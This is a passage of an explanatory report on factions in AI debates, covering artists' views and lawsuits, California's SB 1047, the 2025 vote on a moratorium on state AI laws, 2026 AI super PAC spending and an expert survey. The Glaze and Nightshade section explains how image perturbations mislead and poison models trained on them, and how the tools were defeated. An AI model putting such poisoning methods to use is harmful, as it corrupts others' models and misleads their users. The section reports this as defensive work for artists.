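These totals give only the minimum overlap between views, because they don't show how each person answered. Of the 252 artists, 152 saw a threat and 116 saw a positive development, so at least 16 must have held both views. At least 68 of the 116 who welcomed AI art also wanted companies to disclose their training data. The artists were more divided on ownership, and at least 94 wanted disclosure without claiming to own work in their style.

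Consent and payment are also separate questions, though campaigners usually demand them together. When asked what compensation would be fair, only about a third of the artists chose a flat fee or a share of revenue. The most popular answer, at 22 percent, was no compensation as long as nobody used the work for profit. Another 20 percent would donate their work. An artist can therefore object strongly to a company taking images without permission and still not want its money. In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists who refuse generative AI, one participant compares scraping to "tracing", which means copying someone's drawing without credit or consent and is taboo among fan artists.

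Experience with the tools can change opinions in either direction. *Confrontation or Acceptance* (2024) found that novice visual artists who liked AI had mostly become more positive by using it. But one participant in Jiang and colleagues' survey tried two image generators during early testing and stopped after learning that the makers had used artists' work without permission.

### Artists and ethics researchers

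Jiang had earlier written "AI Art and its Impact on Artists" (2023) with the artists Lauren Brown and Jessica Cheng, the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and five other scholars. They define art as a human activity rooted in culture and experience, and conclude that an image generator is not an artist. They argue that calling software "inspired" by its training images makes it harder to see that a company chose to copy those images. Gebru had made a similar objection to the 2023 pause letter's phrase "powerful digital minds".

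The paper describes lost income, damaged reputations, plagiarism and copyright infringement. It recommends laws that force companies to disclose their training data, and tools that help artists keep their work out of it. Because the paper reviews harms that artists have reported, it shows that these harms occur but not how common they are. It also acknowledges that image generators could have benefits. Sanchez and colleagues later found that reputational harm extended to artists who had used machine learning for years.

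Artists on both sides of this dispute agree that people learn from earlier art. In their letter, artists who use AI give this as a reason to accept the new tools. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, whose founder was one of Jiang's co-authors, published an account of concept artists, who design characters and creatures for films and games. According to that account, these artists also remix a mental library of references, but an image generator draws on about 5 billion images, collected without consent, and produces a picture in seconds. Karla Ortiz, a concept artist, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that image generators compete for artists' jobs using the artists' own stylistic choices.

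This is a strong argument that scale matters, but US copyright protects particular works, not styles. Ortiz's complaint that companies copied images is therefore easier to take to court than the complaint that a machine can now imitate the styles of the artists it competes with.

### Glaze and Nightshade

Computer security researchers at the University of Chicago, including Shawn Shan and Ben Zhao, tried to give artists a technical defense against AI mimicry. For *Glaze* (2023), they surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them professional artists. Ninety-seven percent expected mimicry to reduce some artists' job security, and more than 89 percent had acted or planned to act because of it. Many of this last group thought posting less work online would seriously hurt their careers, because clients find them there.

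Glaze makes small changes to an image so that a model learning from it picks up the wrong style. The software first makes a copy of the image in a very different style, then looks for changes that minimize:

‖F(x + d) − F(t)‖² + α × max(V(d) − p, 0)

Here x is the original image, d is the set of changes, and t is the copy in the other style. F is the list of numbers a model uses to represent an image, so the first term is small when the lists for the altered picture and the copy are similar. V measures how visible the changes are, p is the permitted level, and α sets the penalty for exceeding it. A person might still see a realistic charcoal portrait, while a model represents it as an abstract painting. The researchers reported that Glaze disrupted mimicry more than 92 percent of the time under normal conditions and more than 85 percent against countermeasures.

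The same group released Nightshade in January 2024. Nightshade also alters images, but it is designed to damage the models that companies train on them. For example, a model might learn cat features from a picture that looks like a dog to people. In the group's tests, fewer than 100 such images could corrupt a model's response to a particular prompt. The group said it wanted to make training on unlicensed images so costly that companies would prefer to buy licenses. Nightshade could therefore help artists who want to sell their work to AI companies, as well as those who refuse.

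Neither tool offers lasting protection. In 2024, researchers from ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind defeated Glaze with simple methods such as enlarging an image with AI before training on it. In 2025, another team announced a program that detects and removes Nightshade's changes. Artists cannot update a copy that someone has already downloaded, so an attacker can save today's images and wait for a better method. The tools may still make casual copying harder, but Jiang and colleagues note that researchers know little about how artists use them.

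This work links artists with a community that the press guides rarely mention in connection with art. Glaze grew out of research on inputs that fool machine learning systems. Safety researchers and evaluators also use such inputs to find weaknesses in models.

### The performers' letter on SB 1047

In September 2024, performers intervened in a dispute over SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risk that California's legislature had passed. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safeguards against disasters such as a severe cyberattack or pandemic, and to have a way to shut a model down. The state could also have held developers liable for harm.

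On September 24, more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign California's AI safety bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024) also lists Shonda Rhimes, Ava DuVernay, Pedro Pascal, Mark Ruffalo, Joseph Gordon-Levitt and the songwriter Diane Warren. SAG-AFTRA's president, its chief negotiator and 12 members of its national board signed too. The union had written to Newsom on September 9. It had lobbied on AI before, but had never supported an AI bill that did not directly concern its industry, according to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*.

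The letter's signatories thanked Newsom for signing two bills on digital replicas of performers, then said that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists" but about "protecting everyone". They cited a warning from AI company employees about biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. They also appealed to party loyalty ("We voted for you") and asked Newsom not to side with "a few Silicon Valley giants".

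The signatories and other performers who backed the bill gave different reasons. The director Adam McKay objected to powerful companies operating with little oversight. Jason George, an actor on the union's board, said, "I'm not afraid of AI", but wanted guardrails. The comedian Adam Conover, who backed the bill in a video, dismissed much of the talk of a robot uprising as "fluff and BS and marketing" but said the billionaires running the industry were creating real risks. He supported the same bill as the Center for AI Safety while rejecting much of the story associated with AI safety. As with the 2023 pause letter, support for the policy is weak evidence of what a person expects AI to do.

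Newsom vetoed the bill five days after the letter appeared. The letter shows that famous performers and union leaders were willing to campaign on wider AI risk, but it doesn't show what SAG-AFTRA's roughly 160,000 members thought.

The union also kept working on consent. According to SAG-AFTRA, AB 2602, one of the 2024 replica laws, requires a performer's informed consent before anyone uses a digital replica. SAG-AFTRA also sponsored AB 412, a California bill that would require developers to tell copyright owners how they obtained work for training. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action 'Against AI Abuse'* reports that the union welcomed another state law on performers' likenesses in October 2025. By then the union's president was Sean Astin, who had signed the SB 1047 letter.

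### Lawsuits and campaigns up to late 2026

Ortiz, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists filed the first copyright class action against image-generation companies in January 2023. They are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. The case is still undecided, and no trial date has been set. The judge will hear arguments on September 29, 2027, about whether the case can proceed as a class action and whether to decide it without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

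Authors have obtained more money so far. In June 2025, a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each book. In a separate case, also in June, another judge ruled for Meta but suggested that authors might win with better evidence of harm to the market for their books.

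In October 2026, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, asked a New York court hearing a group of cases against OpenAI not to rely on those two rulings. It argued that AI companies can buy licenses for training data, so taking work without a license deprives its owners of sales.

*Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from August 2026* (Kim, 2026) found that music publishers had brought most of that month's new AI suits, and *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) counted eight more in November. Owners of 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley are seeking nearly $50 million from Anthropic over lyrics, according to Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says*.

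These plaintiffs are often companies or estates, whose interests can differ from those of working artists. A publisher that wins a licensing deal might allow training that a songwriter would have refused. The country musician Jason Isbell's class action against Suno, a music generator, relies on people's rights over their identity and biometric data, which a performer can assert even when a record label owns the recordings. The suit makes no copyright claims, and The Chicks and 15 other plaintiffs joined it on November 24, 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media*.

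Creators have also campaigned outside the courts. In February 2025, more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, released a silent album to protest a British plan to loosen copyright law for AI training. Ed Newton-Rex, the composer who organized it, had founded an AI music company and later resigned from Stability AI over its use of copyrighted work. About 800 artists, including Scarlett Johansson, backed a US campaign for licensing in January 2026. Harfield reports that by November, opposition to an AI copyright proposal was growing in Australia.

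Other artists were using AI as an ordinary tool. After early viewers of the Netflix film *Cliff Booth* thought they saw signs of generative AI, the director David Fincher said in late 2026 that AI had helped match dialogue to lip movements.

### Why the faction guides leave artists out

None of the press guides gives artists a camp or explains the omission. The best reason for leaving them out is that "artist" is an occupation whose members disagree. But the same guides place a few ethics researchers in a camp based on shared concerns, and could have grouped people who want consent and payment in the same way.

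The guides' sorting criteria probably matter more. Most of the guides sort people by how dangerous they think advanced AI will be or how fast they think companies should build it. An illustrator can demand payment for scraped drawings without having an opinion on either question. Justen's test for a tribe would exclude many artists because they see AI mainly as a product that affects their work, but it would not exclude the performers who campaigned for SB 1047. The guides also focus mostly on Silicon Valley and Washington, while artists mostly organize elsewhere. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* argues that the wider public discussion of AI art marginalizes artists too.

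Artists belong on the map because they can impose real costs on companies. Hollywood actors went on strike for 118 days in 2023, and The Verge describes AI as perhaps the biggest obstacle to a settlement. Artists' dispute with AI companies also divides the debate along different lines. AFP's guide places Anthropic's chief executive among the doomers and OpenAI in the cautious middle, but both companies are defending the same practice in the copyright cases.

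## US policy alliances and the 2025 vote on state AI laws

In the United States, fights over AI bills have repeatedly split camps and brought opponents together. These fights are a good test of whether a person's camp shows what they want from government, because they force senators, unions, companies and podcasters to support or oppose a bill.

### SB 1047 in 2024

California's SB 1047, which performers urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign, would have covered models that took more than $100 million and more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Many of its supporters and opponents fit a simple division into two camps, doomers and accelerationists. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Center for AI Safety supported the bill, while Yann LeCun and Marc Andreessen opposed it.

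But such a map would have misplaced several important participants. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had both signed the 2023 statement on extinction, yet OpenAI opposed the bill (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024), while Anthropic considered it good on balance. Vitalik Buterin, who shares much of the accelerationists' optimism about technology, praised it. Elon Musk, who ran his own AI company, supported it.

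Party affiliation was no better a guide to people's positions. Worlab's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI* (2024) describes Musk as being on the same side as labor unions and social justice groups. Andreessen, who supported Donald Trump, was on the other side with former House speaker Nancy Pelosi and progressive congressman Ro Khanna, both Democrats. The article calls AI "the rare issue that hasn't yet sorted into clear partisan camps".

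The bill's backers found the mismatch useful. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that tells their side, opponents in Silicon Valley portrayed the bill as the work of Democrats trying to crush progress. Musk was what Bristow and colleagues call a "surprising validator", and his support made that portrayal hard to believe.

Opponents could object to the bill without dismissing catastrophic risk. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate AI, to avoid a confusing patchwork of state laws, according to Fortune (2024). Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size, whether or not anyone used them for something dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires AI companies to publish assessments of catastrophic risk and protects whistleblowers.

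### The moratorium

House Republicans took up the patchwork argument in May 2025, when they added a clause on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's package of tax and spending cuts. The clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the House exempted laws with criminal penalties, partly so that states could still prosecute people over child sexual abuse material. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, voted for the package and later said she had not known about the clause, according to MeriTalk.

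The Senate was considering the package under reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bill pass with a simple majority but limits provisions that have little to do with the budget. Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025) warned that the moratorium might break this rule. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, offered a version that applied the moratorium only to states that took federal broadband money.

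The two sides disagreed about how much money was at stake. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* describes the June 5 text as covering $500 million in new funds. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said that a later version still held $42 billion "hostage". The law firm Mintz (2025) reported that AI companies disagreed about whether blocking state laws was worth endangering broadband grants.

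Cruz's allies included David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar. Supporters said dozens of different state laws would slow American companies and help China catch up.

### One demand, many reasons

Justen calls the opposition a "horseshoe coalition" because it united the populist right and the progressive left. Its best-known members were Steve Bannon, Josh Hawley, Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders.

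Bannon, Trump's chief strategist in 2017, was by then the host of the podcast "War Room". He distrusted large technology companies in general. Tech Oversight (2025) quotes his ally Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, as saying on the show that AI companies would be able to ignore laws in Florida and Texas that make it harder to censor conservatives.

Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, was a prominent critic of anticompetitive behavior in the technology industry. He vowed to do everything he could to kill the clause, according to NOTUS's *Hawley Says He'll 'Do Everything I Can to Kill' the AI Provision*. The Western Journal also quotes him objecting "as a matter of federalism", meaning that states should keep the power to make their own laws.

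Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, had run for president on a plan to break up the largest technology companies. Sanders, an independent from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, has long warned that the owners of technology companies will use AI to replace workers. Both could oppose the moratorium because they saw it as a favor to companies they already thought too powerful. Hawley could accept much of that argument, but Warren and Sanders would be unlikely to join Davis's campaign for the Florida and Texas laws.

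Organizations were just as varied. Democrats on the Commerce Committee published *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, and later collected more objections in *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The table takes examples from these lists, press reports and Tech Oversight's collection.

| Opponent | Reason for opposing the moratorium |
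|---|---|
| Senator Marsha Blackburn, Tennessee Republican | States protect children, creators and conservatives, while Congress has failed to act |
| Mike Davis | States need to enforce their laws against censoring conservatives |
| National Conference of State Legislatures | Congress would be overreaching and putting children's privacy at risk |
| North American Securities Administrators Association | The public would be exposed to AI-powered scams |
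| Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety | State rules on self-driving cars are needed while federal ones are missing |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy nonprofit | The federal government has a record of inaction on new technology |

Some of these opponents wanted states to pass laws that the others would oppose. Cruz blamed the moratorium's defeat partly on "radical left-wing groups" that he said wanted Democratic states to mandate "woke AI", according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. The moratorium threatened both the laws that Cruz feared and the ones that Davis wanted to protect, so its opponents could unite behind the states' right to regulate without agreeing on what the regulations should be.

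Blackburn's alliance with Cantwell was similarly narrow. Less than a week after they defeated the clause together, Blackburn praised the rest of the package, including its tax cuts and money for a border wall, in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (2025), published by her office. Cantwell had warned in a floor speech that the whole package was dangerous.

### How to read a vote of 99 to 1

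The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. In the last days of June, Blackburn agreed to a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws, such as those protecting children online. According to Techyes, Bannon told The Verge that he was surprised when Davis asked him to campaign against it. Everyone had thought the matter was settled. Critics of the compromise pointed out that the exemptions would not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, a phrase that companies could have argued about in court for years.

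Blackburn withdrew from the deal on June 30 and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the whole clause. She said the provision could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*).

Her decision mattered because Republicans held only 53 of the Senate's 100 seats. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to remove the clause, opponents needed four Republicans to reach 51. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* says Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky had reportedly joined Blackburn in a letter against the clause, and Inside Privacy lists Susan Collins of Maine among the senators who offered the amendment to remove it. Those four would bring the total to 51. If Blackburn had kept to the deal and nobody else had changed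 sides, the vote would have been 50 to 50 and the amendment would have failed.

Once the clause was certain to lose, other Republicans had little reason to defend it in public. Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, urged the Senate to remove it, according to a Politico report that Hendrix quotes. He was one of the 99 senators who voted to do so on July 1. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the clause, but he was not necessarily its strongest supporter.

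Warren's and Sanders's votes are also weak evidence of populism, because every Democrat voted the same way. Better evidence comes from the people and groups who took a position before the outcome was clear. According to Cantwell, they included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and groups ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. Obsolete adds the House Freedom Caucus, on the right of the Republican party, and more than 140 civil society groups that the nonprofit Demand Progress had organized.

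### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, Bannon joined a second alliance of prominent people from communities that rarely campaign together by signing the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably".

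| Community | Examples of signatories |
|---|---|
| Computer scientists | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell |
| Business founders | Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson |
| Conservative media | Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck |
| Former national security officials | Susan Rice, Admiral Mike Mullen |
| Religious thinkers | Paolo Benanti, an adviser to the Vatican on AI |
| Performers and writers | Stephen Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt |

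The wording allows people to sign for different reasons. A computer scientist worried about losing control of AI can sign because of the demand for safety, and someone who mainly objects to a few executives deciding humanity's future can sign because of the demand for public support. The statement also sets no fixed length for the prohibition, so a signatory who expects researchers to solve the safety problem in five years is asking for something like a pause, while one who thinks they never will is asking for a permanent ban.

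The statement does not specify how governments would enforce the prohibition, which might divide the signatories. A worldwide ban would probably need a treaty and international inspectors, and Russell and Rice might accept those more readily than a nationalist like Bannon would. Signing was also a much smaller commitment than voting on a bill, since it bound nobody to a particular law.

### The defense bill and the executive order

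In November 2025, Republican lawmakers tried again to override state AI laws, circulating language they hoped to put in the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump backed the idea, and Sacks shared his post. *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts* quotes Andreessen arguing that "a 50-state patchwork is a startup killer". Within hours, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, called the plan "an insult to voters" and said it would take away the states' sovereignty. More than 290 state lawmakers signed letters against it, according to Justen, and the attempt failed.

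In December, Trump signed an executive order to pressure states over their AI laws, which an order cannot repeal. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over those laws, threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" rules, and directed two federal agencies to develop national standards. Sacks stood beside Trump at the signing. Bannon called the order "entirely unenforceable" and accused "tech bros" of turning Trump's base against him.

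Elected Republicans were quieter. Raw Story, summarizing a report in The Hill, says that Republicans who worried about jobs, intellectual property and children's safety disliked the order but avoided criticizing Trump directly. Their views on AI probably hadn't changed since July, when almost all of them could vote against the moratorium without political risk. Opposing the order meant challenging a president from their own party and possibly endangering their seats, a risk Bannon didn't face because he held no office.

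The order did not stop states from legislating. On December 19, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which imposes safety and reporting requirements on developers of large models.

### Beating China

Both sides of the fight over state laws said their policy would help the United States beat China. Supporters of the moratorium said that conflicting state laws would slow American companies. After it failed, Cruz named China among those who "hated the moratorium". AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) quotes a reply that "everyone in the conservative movement agrees we need to beat China" but that they have "different prescriptions".

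The prescriptions differ because people make different factual assumptions. Suppose two senators both rank American leadership in AI above everything else. One believes that complying with many state laws will delay new models by a year, and so should support a moratorium on those laws. The other believes that without such laws, a scandal will turn voters against AI and companies will stop buying it, and so should oppose the moratorium. Their votes would depend on how they think state laws affect companies, so asking them about China would not help predict those votes.

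The same goal can also produce unusual combinations of policies. Supporters of the moratorium called it a way to beat China. The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit founded in Washington in 2025, opposed it but favored controls on exports of advanced chips to China. This fits Justen's observation that rival tribes use the slogan to sell contradictory policies.

### Populist critics in 2026

Populist critics of AI on the right and left take the same side on some questions, but they hardly form a community. Bannon reaches his followers through a podcast, while much of the left organizes through unions and local campaigns.

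Concern about jobs has become a stronger link between the two wings. In May 2026, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies asked the president to have the government vet powerful AI systems before companies release them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Bannon had been warning for over a year that AI could devastate employment. The request went further than administration officials wanted, as even those who favored testing AI models had backed away from government approval.

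The letter also suggests that states' rights were not Bannon's main concern in 2025. He had defended the states against Washington, but now he wanted Washington to have a large new power. Both positions would restrain AI companies. By the end of 2026, his demand overlapped with the legislation Amodei proposed, although Amodei ran one of the companies Bannon wanted to restrain.

Another signatory was Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI. His organization had run advertisements with different messages for different political audiences. That is a sensible way to build an alliance around a demand, but supporters may have heard quite different reasons for joining.

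Congress soon tested whether a federal law could satisfy such an alliance. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions and consumer advocates objected, and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

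Groups with these different objections would probably want different bills. Tougher audits might have won over the safety group, but a union that relies on state law to protect workers would still have opposed the freeze. The 2025 coalition never had to choose between such bills because it only had to vote against the freeze.

### Policy groups and the people who fund them

Several kinds of organization took part in these fights. Think tanks, such as the Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress, publish research and advise one party more than the other. Advocacy nonprofits, such as Demand Progress and Americans for Responsible Innovation, lobby and collect signatures. Associations of officials defend their members' powers. Political committees spend money on elections. The largest are super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums but cannot legally coordinate their spending with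 candidates.

Two rival networks of super PACs focus on AI. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that none of the money went to elections.

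Each network has one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans, so party labels do not distinguish the networks. Looking at a single donation can also be misleading. As of April 2026, OpenAI was the only funder of the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation to protect children, and had pledged it $10 million. OpenAI's president was meanwhile among the largest donors to a network that wants to override state AI laws. The two donations are compatible if OpenAI wants rules that it has helped write, but a reader who knew about only one would misjudge what OpenAI's leaders want.

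Mapping AI's *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape* attempts to chart all these groups. It was still in a test version before the 2026 elections. The project calls Justen's guide a useful account of the ideological camps, but aims to show where particular people and organizations stand on particular questions. It sorts participants into 12 categories, including frontier labs, chip companies, government, investors, labor and civil society, and "ethics, bias and rights".

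Most of these categories group people by type of organization, and the moratorium divided several of them. Cruz and Blackburn would both be listed under government. AI companies were split, while think tanks from opposite ends of the political spectrum agreed. Bannon would presumably be listed under "Media & public discourse", along with the journalists who report on him. Super PACs don't clearly fit any of the listed categories. The project's plan to record each participant's position on specific issues is therefore much more promising than its categories.

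The mapmakers also have a political aim. In *About this project*, the five-person working group says it takes existential risk seriously, wants AI's benefits distributed widely, and plans to use the map to build a coordinated policy agenda before the 2028 elections. It also invites people in the field to suggest entries, which helps fill gaps, but well-connected groups are more likely to hear about the invitation. People who want to build a coalition also have a reason to look harder for agreement than for disputes.

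### The 2026 elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to the writer Molly White's tracker, cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The table shows five of the races.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
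| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), including money from a pro–data center committee | | Graham lost |
| Florida's 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska Senate | | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |
| Montana's 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | | Flint conceded |

In the Florida race, the network that wants light AI regulation supported the Democrat, and the network that wants stronger safeguards supported the Republican. This is the reverse of what one would expect if Republicans opposed AI regulation and Democrats favored it. The networks' choices may reflect each candidate's chances of winning, or each network's wish for allies in both parties, more than either party's position on AI.

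The two networks spent far more on the New York primary in June than on any of the other contests. Bores, a state assemblymember, had co-written the RAISE Act. Sledge calculates that the networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, 42 percent of their total spending in that year's primaries. Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

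After that, the networks became cautious. By late October, only 5 percent of AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, according to Sledge. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline", won in South Carolina. The same night, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

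Win rates are a poor measure of what such money achieves, because a committee can get an excellent record by giving small sums to candidates who were going to win anyway. The spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency committee that AI groups copied, advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto or AI committees had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a known result.

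These losses do not show that AI money hurt candidates. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and although most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races lost, so did many other Republicans. Measuring the money's effect would require comparing these candidates with similar ones who received none. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) says that anger over data centers helped Democrats in important races, but *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) observes that AI was rarely the headline issue. Both may be right, since anger over a local data center can decide a close race without AI dominating the national campaign.

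Klaassen and colleagues expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the election, but think the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight. Such a standard would need supporters who agree on its contents. Blackburn has said she would accept a moratorium once Congress passes its own protections for children and privacy. Other members of the 2025 coalition want states to keep their powers whatever Congress does.

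## What surveys show about camps among experts

Votes and signatures show which side people took on a bill, but rarely what they expect AI to do. Researchers can use surveys to ask about those expectations and to test whether a person's answer to one question predicts their answer to another, which co-authorship networks cannot show. If the labels describe real camps, experts who worry about catastrophe should also agree with one another about how AI systems will behave, when powerful ones will arrive and how fast companies should build them.

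### Nine statements about AI

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, work experience or publications in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and estimates that about 10 percent responded. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

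The table gives each group's average answer. The last column is the gap between safety researchers and academics, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out all the answers to that statement were.

| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.0 |
| 2. Some AIs may have welfare we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 | 0.85 |
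| 3. Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 1.0 |
| 4. Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 0.5 |
| 5. Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.4 |
| 6. We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.2 |
| 7. Self-preservation drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 0.35 |
| 8. Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 0.1 |
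| 9. Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 0.7 |

For statement 5, the calculation is (3.27 − 1.57) / 1.19, or about 1.4. For statement 7, it is (3.71 − 3.35) / 1.03, or about 0.35. If safety researchers and academics were equally large groups whose answers followed bell curves with those spreads, someone who knew only a person's group could guess whether that person's answer was above or below the midpoint between the two averages. The guess would be right about 76 times in 100 for statement 5 and about 57 times in 100 for statement 7, compared with 50 by chance.

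The label "safety researcher" therefore predicts an expert's answer about catastrophe well but the answer about self-preservation poorly. A drive for self-preservation is an important step in the usual argument for catastrophe, but an academic can accept that step and still reject the conclusion, either because they think AGI is far away or because they think people could switch the system off. Safety researchers and academics differ widely on both of those points.

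Academics and industry researchers, by contrast, gave similar answers. Their averages differed by less than 0.4 standard deviations on every statement, so these results give little support for putting universities and companies in different camps.

### How few people the averages represent

Every average for safety researchers is a multiple of one seventh (1.57 is 11/7, for example, and 3.71 is 26/7), which suggests that only about seven safety researchers rated the statements. The industry averages are consistent with 14 raters, and the academic averages with about 55.

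Field's breakdown by occupation doesn't fit a sample of 111 either. The shares (66.3 percent academics, 16.3 percent industry, 9.3 percent safety researchers and 8.1 percent others) match 57, 14, 8 and 7 people out of 86. Only 87 respondents reached the final third of the survey, so Field may have asked about occupation there.

The group of safety researchers had only seven people, so one person's answer can reverse a result. If one of them had strongly disagreed with statement 7 instead of agreeing, the group's average would have dropped from 3.71 to 3.29, below the academics' average. With groups this small, the margin of error on each gap is roughly 0.8 standard deviations either way. The gap on statement 5 is too large to be explained by sampling error, but the gap on statement 7 could be zero or substantial.

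The seven are also unlikely to be typical. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program in Cambridge, which also funded the survey.

### Clusters of statements, not of people

Field concludes that experts "cluster into two viewpoints". People who see AI as a controllable tool think that it will have no goals of its own, that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn it off. Those who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself and think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

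The evidence for these viewpoints is a network of correlations between answers. Field linked two statements if the correlation was at least 0.25 and unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the links are stronger, but 0.25 is a low minimum. If two opinions each divided people evenly and correlated at 0.25, knowing a person's view on one would let you guess their view on the other correctly 62.5 percent of the time.

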